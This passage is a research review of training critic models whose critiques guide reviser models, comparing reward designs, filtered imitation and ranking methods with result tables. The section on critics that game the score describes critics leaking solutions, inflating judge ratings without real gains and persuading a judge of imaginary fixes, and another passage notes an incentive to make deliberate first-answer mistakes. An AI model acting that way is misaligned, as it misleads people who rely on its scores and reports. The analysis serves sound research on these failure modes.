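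### Fitting the critic to the reviser

A critique that reads well may ask for more than the reviser can do. In one example from Kim and colleagues, two untrained critics commented on the same martial-arts story. The smaller one asked for a rival and an ending that showed how the hero's journey affected society, and the reviser, Qwen3-8B, made most of the changes. The larger one asked for a redesign that would link the symbolism, the rival, the climax and the dialogue. Qwen3-8B added a few symbols and improved one exchange, but left the rival unconnected to the climax. The judge rated the larger critic's critique higher for quality (9.00 against 8.33), but rated the resulting revision much lower for following the advice (3.50 against 8.75).

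Kim and colleagues chose this story to illustrate the problem. Across 1,000 writing tasks, critiques from larger critics led to slightly better revisions in all five comparisons. The average advantage was 0.09 on a 10-point scale, which they describe as little. On the 100-point scale of the table above, it would be 0.9 points, about as much as the reviser gained from a second try. Larger revisers gained about four times that much when they received the same critiques as smaller ones. The critic's ability matters, but the reviser's seems to matter more.

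To test how much the match between critic and reviser matters, Kim and colleagues trained three critics with TAIScore, each on the revisions of a different model. They then used each critic to train Qwen3-8B to prefer its revised texts to its first ones. Qwen3-8B's score rose by 3.63 points with the critic trained on its own revisions, by 2.75 with the one trained on Qwen3-4B's and by 2.29 with the one trained on Llama-3.2-3B's. Both mismatched critics did worse than critics trained on Qwen3-8B's own revisions with the rival rewards, which raised the score by 2.85 and 3.30 points. In this test, the choice of reviser for training therefore mattered at least as much as the choice of reward.

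A critic can also become less suited to the reviser if the reviser keeps learning. In *No More Stale Feedback*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained agents to shop on a simulated website (WebShop), do household tasks (ALFWorld), run virtual science experiments (SciWorld) and answer questions by searching (DeepSearch). The agent made an attempt, the critic commented and the agent tried again. The researchers compared training with a critic that learned alongside the agent to training with a frozen critic and to GRPO training with no critic.

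| Agent and training | WebShop | ALFWorld | SciWorld | DeepSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, no critic | 82.4 | 87.5 | 79.1 | 33.3 |
| 4B, frozen critic | 83.6 | 85.8 | 68.6 | 40.3 |
| 4B, critic trained alongside | 90.0 | 91.3 | 82.9 | 47.3 |
| 7B, no critic | 83.6 | 89.5 | 81.2 | 42.3 |
| 7B, frozen critic | 85.0 | 92.5 | 72.2 | 42.5 |
| 7B, critic trained alongside | 90.0 | 93.8 | 85.6 | 46.8 |

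On SciWorld, the agents scored 9 to 11 points lower with the frozen critic than with no critic. Li and colleagues suggest that the agents relied too much on outdated advice. One misleading suggestion can also make an agent fail a SciWorld task, because completing a main step out of order counts as failure.

The critic trained alongside the agent did change its advice as the agent improved. Another model classified its critiques on WebShop and found that the share giving general advice fell from 62% early in training to 9% late in training, while the share identifying a precise error rose from 13% to 42%.

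But the experiment doesn't clearly show that a good critic became outdated as the agent changed. Li and colleagues seem to have frozen the critic from the start, so it would have been an untrained model throughout. A fairer test would train a critic with an early version of the agent, freeze it, and compare it with one that kept learning. The training curves offer some indirect evidence that a frozen critic becomes outdated, because on WebShop it looked strong early on and fell behind later.

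Li and colleagues also gave more weight to improvements in attempts that were already good. If an attempt's score rises from s to s′, on a scale from 0 to 1, the critic receives

ln( (1.1 − s) / (1.1 − s′) )

Raising a score from 0.1 to 0.15 earns a reward of 0.05, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 earns 0.29. A fall brings a penalty equal to the reward for the opposite rise, so spoiling a nearly perfect attempt brings a large penalty. When the reward was the plain difference in scores instead, the 4-billion-parameter agent's result fell from 90.0 to 86.7 on WebShop and from 82.9 to 78.6 on SciWorld.

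This critic's task was easier than most, because it saw the official score of each attempt and had instructions to return "none" if the score was perfect. It did not have to judge whether the attempt was right, so we can learn little from the results about false complaints from a critic that has to judge that without the score.

### Rewarding the reviser for the way its answer changes

The reward can also go to the reviser, for correcting wrong answers and keeping right ones. *ReCrit* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3.5 models to answer multiple-choice science questions under challenge. The critiques were fixed messages that opposed the answer, supported it or asked neutrally for a check. The researchers chose among them at random, so a message's tone gave no clue to whether the answer was right.

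The reward has four values:

- 1 for correcting a wrong answer
- 0.6 for keeping a right one
- −0.1 for leaving a wrong answer wrong
- −1 for giving up a right answer

Losing a right answer therefore lowers the reward by 1.6 compared with keeping it, while correcting a wrong one raises it by 1.1 compared with leaving it wrong. With k = 0.6 and f = 0.3, the cut-off for revising an answer would be 0.34, which is somewhat more cautious than the 0.43 that maximises accuracy. The correction score from *Critique-RL* moves the cut-off much further from 0.43, but towards revising too often.

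The table shows how results changed as Xu and colleagues added parts of the method to the 9-billion-parameter model. Each figure is a share of all questions, averaged over tests in chemistry, biology and earth science.

| Training | Wrong made right | Right made wrong | Right after the challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8% | 2.7% | 45.4% |
| Reward for the final answer only | 3.9% | 3.7% | 45.0% |
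| Four-way reward | 7.5% | 3.3% | 50.1% |
| Adjusted weights | 7.3% | 2.2% | 51.2% |
| More weight on the second answer | 8.1% | 1.7% | 53.0% |
| Separate model for the final answer | 13.5% | 4.6% | 55.6% |

Rewarding only the final answer increased corrections and breakages almost equally. The four-way reward increased corrections much more than breakages, and further adjustments reduced breakages. Both rewards favour right final answers, but the four-way reward also distinguishes a repaired answer from one that was already right. This distinction affected training because each group included several first answers to the same question. If all the critiques in a group were about a single first answer, as in Xie and colleagues' system, GRPO would cancel the difference between the two rewards.

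The last row is less impressive than it looks because the added model in effect gives the system another try. It reads the question and the candidate answers, reasons briefly and chooses a final option. With it, the system lost about 10% of its initially right answers, compared with 6% before any training, but came out ahead because it also corrected about a quarter of its wrong answers. The 4-billion-parameter system improved similarly, from 38.2% to 51.5% after the challenge.

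Raising the penalty for failing to correct a wrong answer from 0 to 0.1 increased corrections from 3.5% to 5.1%. At 0.4, corrections fell sharply and the model changed more right answers to wrong ones. Too large a penalty can apparently encourage a reviser to change answers indiscriminately.

The four-way reward also creates a perverse incentive, since a model earns more by correcting a wrong first answer (1) than by being right from the start (0.6). Xu and colleagues updated the model mainly on its second answer, which should limit this incentive. Initial accuracy showed no consistent sign of deliberate mistakes, falling by about one point in the smaller model and rising by about one point in the larger.

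These critiques contained no information about the specific answer. The method therefore trains a model to reconsider its own work when challenged, and the study does not show how well the model would handle a detailed but false critique.

### Critics that game the score

A reward for right revisions does not require the critic to explain anything. The critic could solve the problem itself and give the reviser the answer. This may be harmless if the only goal is a right answer, but it defeats the purpose of a critique meant to help a person check the work. It also makes the reviser depend on the critic's ability to solve the problem.

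Some prompts discourage the critic from giving away the solution. Kim and colleagues told the critic not to rewrite the text. Li and colleagues allowed at most two brief, high-level suggestions and told the critic not to refer to specific passages, though their stated aim was stable training. But a critic may learn to ignore such instructions if breaking them earns a higher reward. Neither of these studies nor *Critique-RL* measured how often a trained critic gave away a solution. A simple test would be to compare the revised answers with the critic's own answers to the same problems.

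The instruction would make little difference for sarcasm detection because there are only two possible labels. A critic that calls the first answer wrong also reveals which label to choose instead. It can then earn the reward for a successful revision by judging the first answer correctly, even if its advice is useless.

*Critique-RL* includes one check of critique quality, in which GPT-4o was given the solutions and assessed 600 critiques that had led to successful repairs. It judged the critique's verdict correct in 96.2% of cases and rated 93.3% of the critiques as high in quality, so about 23 repairs followed a mistaken verdict. Because the sample contained only successes, it can't be used to estimate how often the critic misled the reviser.

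When a model scores the revisions, the critic may learn to raise the scores without improving the revisions. Pan, He and colleagues (2024) showed in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* that scores can rise this way even without training. They had a language model edit essays in response to feedback and ratings from the same model acting as a judge. Over several rounds, the ratings rose while quality as judged by people stayed the same or fell. Training a critic on such ratings could make the problem worse, since it would reward whatever raises them. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a flawed scorer could mislead both the critic and the agent in their own method.

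In the summarizing experiment in *Critique-RL*, a trained critic raised the average score of news summaries from 19.7 to 20.8. The same reward model provided both the training scores and the test scores. The improvement may be real, but the experiment provides no independent evidence for it.

TAIScore could be easier to game than an outcome reward in one respect, because its judge reads the critique. A persuasive critique might convince the judge that a trivial or imaginary weakness is important and that the revision has fixed it. Kim and colleagues included some safeguards against this: they used WritingBench's own evaluator for the final scores, and the judge that selected revisions for training Qwen3-8B was not given the critiques.

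Claude Opus 4.8 also rescored 800 of the revisions. It agreed with the original judge, gpt-oss-120B, on 77.9% of the pairs in which both had a preference. But an apparently untrained Qwen3-8B wrote both the critiques and the revisions in that sample. The two judges could still disagree about critiques from a critic trained on thousands of examples to score well with one of them.

As a better check, three human annotators compared texts for 50 writing tasks. The majority preferred the text from the model trained with the TAIScore critic to the original model's in 42 cases, and preferred the original's in 3. The majority also preferred the TAIScore-trained model's texts, by 35 to 7, to those from a model whose training used the untrained 120-billion-parameter critic. The gains are therefore unlikely to exist only in the judge's scores. The annotators did not compare TAIScore with the outcome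 reward, so only model scores support the claim that TAIScore is the better reward.

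## Whether filtering example critiques is enough

Supervised critics may do harm because their example critiques are poor, not because of imitation itself. If so, discarding the example critiques that don't help the reviser and imitating the rest would fix the problem with less compute than reinforcement learning.

### How filtering and ranking work

To filter critiques by their effect, researchers have a model write several critiques of each first answer, and the reviser writes a new answer for each critique. They check the new answers, discard the critiques that led to wrong ones, and train the critic to imitate the rest.

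Filtering depends on the revised answer, which plain imitation ignores. Suppose the critic writes critique c with probability p(c), and the revision that follows is right with probability u(c). If the critic then learns to imitate its own filtered critiques of an answer perfectly, it will write c with probability proportional to p(c)·u(c).

False complaints can pass this filter because the reviser sometimes ignores them. As an invented example, suppose a critic responds to a right answer with a no-change critique 70% of the time and a false complaint 30% of the time, and the reviser keeps the answer after 60% of the complaints. Out of 100 critiques, the filter discards 12 complaints and keeps 18, so about 20% of the remaining 88 critiques are false complaints. Retraining the critic on these 88 and filtering its new critiques lowers the share to 13%, and a third round lowers it to 8%. Most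 of the problem therefore remains after one round, and repeating the process for many rounds amounts to a slow form of reinforcement learning.

The filtered examples also include no critiques labelled as harmful. Training treats a false complaint that the reviser happened to ignore the same as a sound critique. If every critique of an answer failed, that answer drops out of training.

Ranking critiques makes use of the failed ones. Researchers compare critiques of the same answer and train the critic, for example with DPO, to prefer those that led to better revisions. The critic then learns which critiques to avoid as well as which to copy.

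Both methods usually use critiques collected before training, which can become outdated as the critic or the reviser changes. *CAFE* (2026) trains one model both to search for information and to give feedback on searches. To address this problem, it builds new pairs of good and bad feedback from the latest searches in each round. When Kim and colleagues alternated between training the critic and training the writer, the writer's score rose by 4.4 points, compared with 3.6 points with a TAIScore critic that did not keep adapting.

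### Filtered critics that gained little or did harm

Filtering example critiques by outcome does not guarantee that the trained critic will do no harm. The supervised critics in *Critique-RL* lowered accuracy on AQuA even though every example critique they learned from had led to a correct revision. Training the critic further to imitate its own successful critiques (STaR) did not prevent this, and the larger reviser's accuracy still fell from 63.4% to 57.9%.

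In *RefCritic*, Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) filtered critiques by whether the verdict was correct, not by whether the revision succeeded. They also removed critiques that broke the instructions or risked giving away the solution. This left about 10,000 critiques from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, which two 14-billion-parameter models learned to imitate. Each trained model then criticised answers from its original version, which revised an answer only if the critic called it wrong.

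The table shows the percentage of correct answers on two years of AIME, a mathematics competition, and on OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems. The second reward stage continued from the first, using either the verdict reward alone or that reward plus one for repairing wrong answers.

| Critic | Qwen, AIME 2025 | Qwen, AIME 2024 | Qwen, OlympiadBench | DeepSeek, AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
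| None (first answers) | 14.4 | 13.7 | 45.8 | 49.1 |
| Untrained | 14.5 | 13.7 | 45.8 | 50.0 |
| Filtered imitation | 15.0 | 15.2 | 46.6 | 51.3 |
| Verdict reward, first stage | 18.5 | 19.1 | 51.4 | 55.1 |
| Verdict reward, both stages | 19.6 | 21.7 | 53.6 | |
| Verdict reward, then both rewards | 21.2 | 23.0 | 55.7 | 56.3 |

Filtered imitation did no net harm here, but the gains were small. On AIME 2025, it raised the Qwen critic's judging accuracy from 51.8% to 80.6%. Only 14.4% of Qwen's answers were right, however, so a critic that called every answer wrong would have been right about 86% of the time. Tang and colleagues found that the supervised critics often located an error but gave vague advice or merely restated the problem.

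Reinforcement learning helped much more, and most of the improvement came from rewarding the verdict. Adding the reward for successful revisions raised Qwen's accuracy by 1.3 to 2.1 points over equally long training on the verdict alone.

Part of the improvement may come from longer reasoning. The researchers removed the reasoning from the Qwen critic's training examples. Its critiques averaged fewer than 500 tokens after imitation and grew to about 3,500 during reinforcement learning. The experiment shows that filtering examples for correct verdicts was not enough, but the same model might have succeeded with longer examples chosen for their effect on revisions.

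### Ranking critiques by their effect

*Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (Yu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) introduced refinement-oriented critique optimization (RCO), which scores critiques by their effect on the reviser. For each of 8,000 first answers, a critic wrote four critiques, and the reviser wrote five new answers using each critique. Another model, Qwen2.5-72B, compared each new answer with the first answer twice, swapping their order the second time. A critique's utility U is the average result, where a better revision counts as 1, an equal one as 0.5 and a worse one as 0.

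If p₀ is the critic's original probability for a critique, RCO trains the critic towards

p(c) = p₀(c) · exp(U(c)/β) / Z

Z makes the probabilities add up to 1, and RCO estimates it from the four critiques. With β at 0.1, as in the study, the formula separates good and bad critiques much more sharply than filtering does. If the four critiques have utilities of 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, RCO aims to make the first about 3.9 times as probable as before and to cut each of the middle two to about 7% of its original probability. Imitating the filtered critiques perfectly would make the first 1.8 times as probable and leave the middle two unchanged.

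RCO's target also maximises utility minus a KL penalty, so the method is closer to reinforcement learning on a fixed set of critiques than to imitation. Its success is therefore weak evidence about imitation alone.

Yu and colleagues compared RCO with a critic trained on preferences between critiques, which Qwen2.5-72B judged without seeing the revisions. The table shows average utility, as judged by GPT-4 and multiplied by 100, on dialogue, summaries, questions, mathematics and code. Direct revision scored 72.6.

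| Starting critic | Before training | Ranked by the critique itself | Ranked by the revisions (RCO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 70.8 | 72.3 | 81.1 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 73.5 | 73.5 | 81.9 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 75.8 | 72.9 | 84.3 |
| Auto-J-13B | 69.7 | 74.2 | 78.8 |
| UltraCM-13B | 63.6 | 73.8 | 78.8 |

Auto-J and UltraCM, supervised critics from earlier projects, scored lowest before further training, and both were worse than direct revision. Training with RCO raised both well above direct revision. Training on rankings of the critiques themselves only brought them to about the same level as direct revision.

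Tests with known answers show the harm more clearly. Revising with Auto-J's critiques lowered accuracy on seven of ten tests, though some of the drops were tiny. The largest drop, from 33.1% to 28.7%, was on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. After RCO training, the same critic's critiques raised accuracy on that test to 40.9%. They also raised accuracy above its initial level on the other nine tests, and raised it higher than direct revision did on every test except GPQA. The results do not show how much of these gains came from fewer breakages.

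The critics trained with RCO also helped a larger reviser not used in their training. LLaMA-3-70B scored 87.5 when it revised without a critique and 89.1 to 93.6 with critiques from the RCO critics. With critiques from the same critics before RCO, it scored only 71.4 to 82.9, worse than with no critique. The RCO critics had trained on four revisers, which may have made their critiques less specific to one model.

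In a human evaluation of 200 answers, judges preferred RCO's critiques to those of the critic trained on preferences between critiques in 38.0% of cases, and the reverse in 29.5%. They preferred RCO's revisions by a wider margin, 47.5% to 27.0%. The other critic once described koldskål, a Danish buttermilk dish, as a soup with pickled vegetables, so an attractive critique can evidently contain a false premise. However, that critic was also trained with DPO rather than RCO's formula, so the choice of what to rank may not explain the whole difference.

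The study by Yu and colleagues shows that a fixed set of critiques can be enough when the critic learns from their scores. But they did not train a critic to imitate only the critiques with the highest utility, so the study does not show whether the good critiques would have been enough without the bad ones.

### Imitating successful self-critiques

Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) come closer to that test in *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection*, although their critic also writes the revised answer. They had a reasoning model answer mathematics problems and then critique its own answers, ending each critique with a revised answer. They kept only the critiques whose revised answer was right, whether or not the first answer had been, and trained the model to imitate those critiques.

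To measure the effect, Wang and colleagues had Qwen2.5-Math-7B answer the 30 problems of AIME 2024, then had the trained model, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, critique and correct those answers. They report the results as shares of all problems, and the table shows them as numbers of problems.

| Training of the model that corrected the answers | Right at first | Wrong made right | Right made wrong | Right at the end |
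|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Imitation of its own filtered critiques | 7 | 4 | 1 | 10 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 7 | 9 | 1 | 15 |
| Imitation of critiques by the full DeepSeek-R1 | 7 | 6 | 1 | 12 |

Filtered imitation reduced the number of broken answers from two to one, which is too small a change to draw a conclusion from. The rise in corrections from one to four is more encouraging but still small. Reinforcement learning added five corrections and left the number of broken answers unchanged. Imitating a stronger model's critiques produced two more right answers than imitating the model's own, so better examples may bring part of the benefit without reinforcement learning.

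The model could also have done better by ignoring the first answers. Without them, it solved 55.6% of these problems before training, but only 20.0% when it had to critique and correct Qwen's solutions. After reinforcement learning, the figures were 63.1% and 50.0%. Much of the improvement may therefore be the model regaining its ability to solve a problem after reading a wrong solution. A critic that writes advice for a separate reviser would need other skills too.

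Reinforcement learning here rewarded the model both for its final answer and for how well it checked its work while solving a problem. GPT-4o scored the checking, giving at most 2 out of 10 if the model called a correct step wrong. On AIME 2024, a smaller model reached about 49% with both rewards and 42% to 44% with either one alone.

Wang and colleagues also varied the share of examples that confirmed a right answer. With 1,000 corrections and no confirmations, the model's average score on four tests was 60.8%. With 500 confirmations it was 61.7%, and with 3,000 it was 60.2%. These scores are for answering questions directly, so they do not show whether confirmations keep a model from changing right answers to wrong ones when it revises.

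### Training the reviser instead

An older experiment does show how confirmations affect breakages. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, trained Gemini 1.5 Flash to answer a mathematics problem and then try again. A fixed instruction that the solution might contain an error prompted the second attempt, and the experiment used no separate critic or written critique.

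STaR, one kind of imitation, used the model's own successful corrections. Another kind paired wrong answers with right ones from separate attempts. The researchers also tried adding examples in which both answers were right. All figures in the table are shares of the 500 test problems.

| Training | Right at first | Wrong made right | Right made wrong | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 4.6% | 15.8% | 41.4% |
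| STaR, corrections only | 55.4% | 5.4% | 19.6% | 41.2% |
| STaR, with right answers kept | 53.6% | 2.6% | 2.2% | 54.0% |
| Paired answers, corrections only | 52.4% | 5.4% | 3.6% | 54.2% |
| Paired answers, with right answers kept | 55.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 55.0% |
| Reinforcement learning (SCoRe) | 60.0% | 5.8% | 1.4% | 64.4% |

STaR's filter kept only corrections, so the model had no examples of leaving a right answer alone. After training, it broke 35% of its right answers, up from 30% before. Adding the missing examples reduced this to 4%. Choosing better examples therefore removed nearly all the harm, as the rival explanation predicts. But corrections also fell by half, and revision produced a net gain of only two problems. With the paired answers, the additional examples stopped the model from changing any result.

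Kumar and colleagues identified two causes for these weak results. One was that the mistakes in the training examples differed from those the model made later, a problem similar to the one Akyürek and colleagues suspected in the sorting task. As training on paired answers went on, the model got better at correcting the kind of answers in its examples and worse at correcting its own new ones. In a test on code, a model trained by imitation repaired another model's programs almost as well as one trained by reinforcement learning (59.8% against 60.6%). When the models revised their own programs, accuracy fell from 56.1% to 54.3% for the model trained by imitation but rose from 52.4% to 64.6% for the one trained by reinforcement learning.

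The other cause was that likelihood training improved the model's first answer and taught it to repeat that answer with trivial changes or none. Fresh examples would not solve this, because a model can score well in training by getting the first answer right and then copying it.

Ordinary reinforcement learning collapsed in the same way, improving both answers but not the difference between them. Kumar and colleagues therefore began by training the model on its second answer, while a KL penalty kept its first answer close to the original model's. They then trained it on both answers, with a bonus for the second equal to a multiple of R(y′) − R(y). When they replaced reinforcement learning in this last stage with STaR, revision still raised accuracy by 2.2 points, half as much as with the full method.

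Newer results also suggest that switching from imitation to reinforcement learning is not enough by itself. When Xu and colleagues trained revisers to handle fixed challenges, the smaller model's final accuracy rose by 0.9 points with imitation, 2.2 with DPO and 2.4 with GRPO. Their own method raised it by 13.3 points.

These problems affect a separate critic differently. A reviser in training can avoid the need for corrections by improving its first answer, but a critic working with a fixed reviser can't change that answer. Subtracting R(y) therefore makes no difference to the critic's expected update, though it discourages a model that writes both answers from copying the first one. The critic can still learn to write too many no-change critiques, which are its counterpart to trivial edits.

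Mismatch is also less of a problem with a fixed reviser, because the first answers come from the same source before and after training. A critique that helped with an answer when the researchers collected the critiques should still help later. This may be one reason RCO worked without collecting new critiques during training.

Jin and colleagues used filtered critiques to train the reviser as well. In each round, the stronger model wrote eight answers to every question, the weaker model criticised them, and the stronger model revised them. They kept a critique only if it was relevant and useful and the revised answer was right. They then trained the stronger model to produce, without the critique, the same token probabilities it produced with the critique.

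On instruction tasks, the stronger model's average accuracy rose from 61.6% to 68.7%. On 121 science questions, the stronger model had 4 billion parameters, and its accuracy rose from 38.2% to 42.7% after six rounds but fell to 39.3% after ten. Each round added critiques of the model's latest answers, but the published algorithm kept the earlier ones, so outdated critiques could accumulate. Jin and colleagues did not train a version without the filter, so the results do not show what either check contributed.

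Their earlier tests without training suggest that selecting critiques by outcome can find useful ones. On GPQA Diamond, with four tries per question, the model solved 80.3% of the questions when it reused a critique that had corrected one answer, against 72.2% with a randomly chosen critique. But the selection used the correct answers to the test questions, and one of the four tries was the answer the critique had already corrected.

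### When filtering may suffice

In these studies, filtered imitation worked best at removing a clear fault in the examples. If the examples contain only corrections, adding cases where the answer should stay the same can prevent most breakages. This may be enough if the aim is only to avoid making answers worse, but the critic or reviser may become too cautious to correct much.

Filtering is less likely to suffice when the critic has to tell subtle errors from correct work. The filtered examples show what a good critique looks like, but not which similar critiques would mislead the reviser. The losses on AQuA show that this gap can matter even if every example led to a correct revision. Ranking critiques by their effect on revisions is a reasonable alternative when the reviser is fixed and researchers can score many revisions. If the reviser is learning too, they also need to keep collecting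 new critiques.

No study here directly compared imitating successful critiques, ranking all critiques, and reinforcement learning. A direct comparison would require training the same separate critic on the same critiques with each method, then counting the wrong answers corrected and the right answers made wrong. Without one, the evidence supports filtered imitation more strongly as a first stage than as a replacement for reward training.
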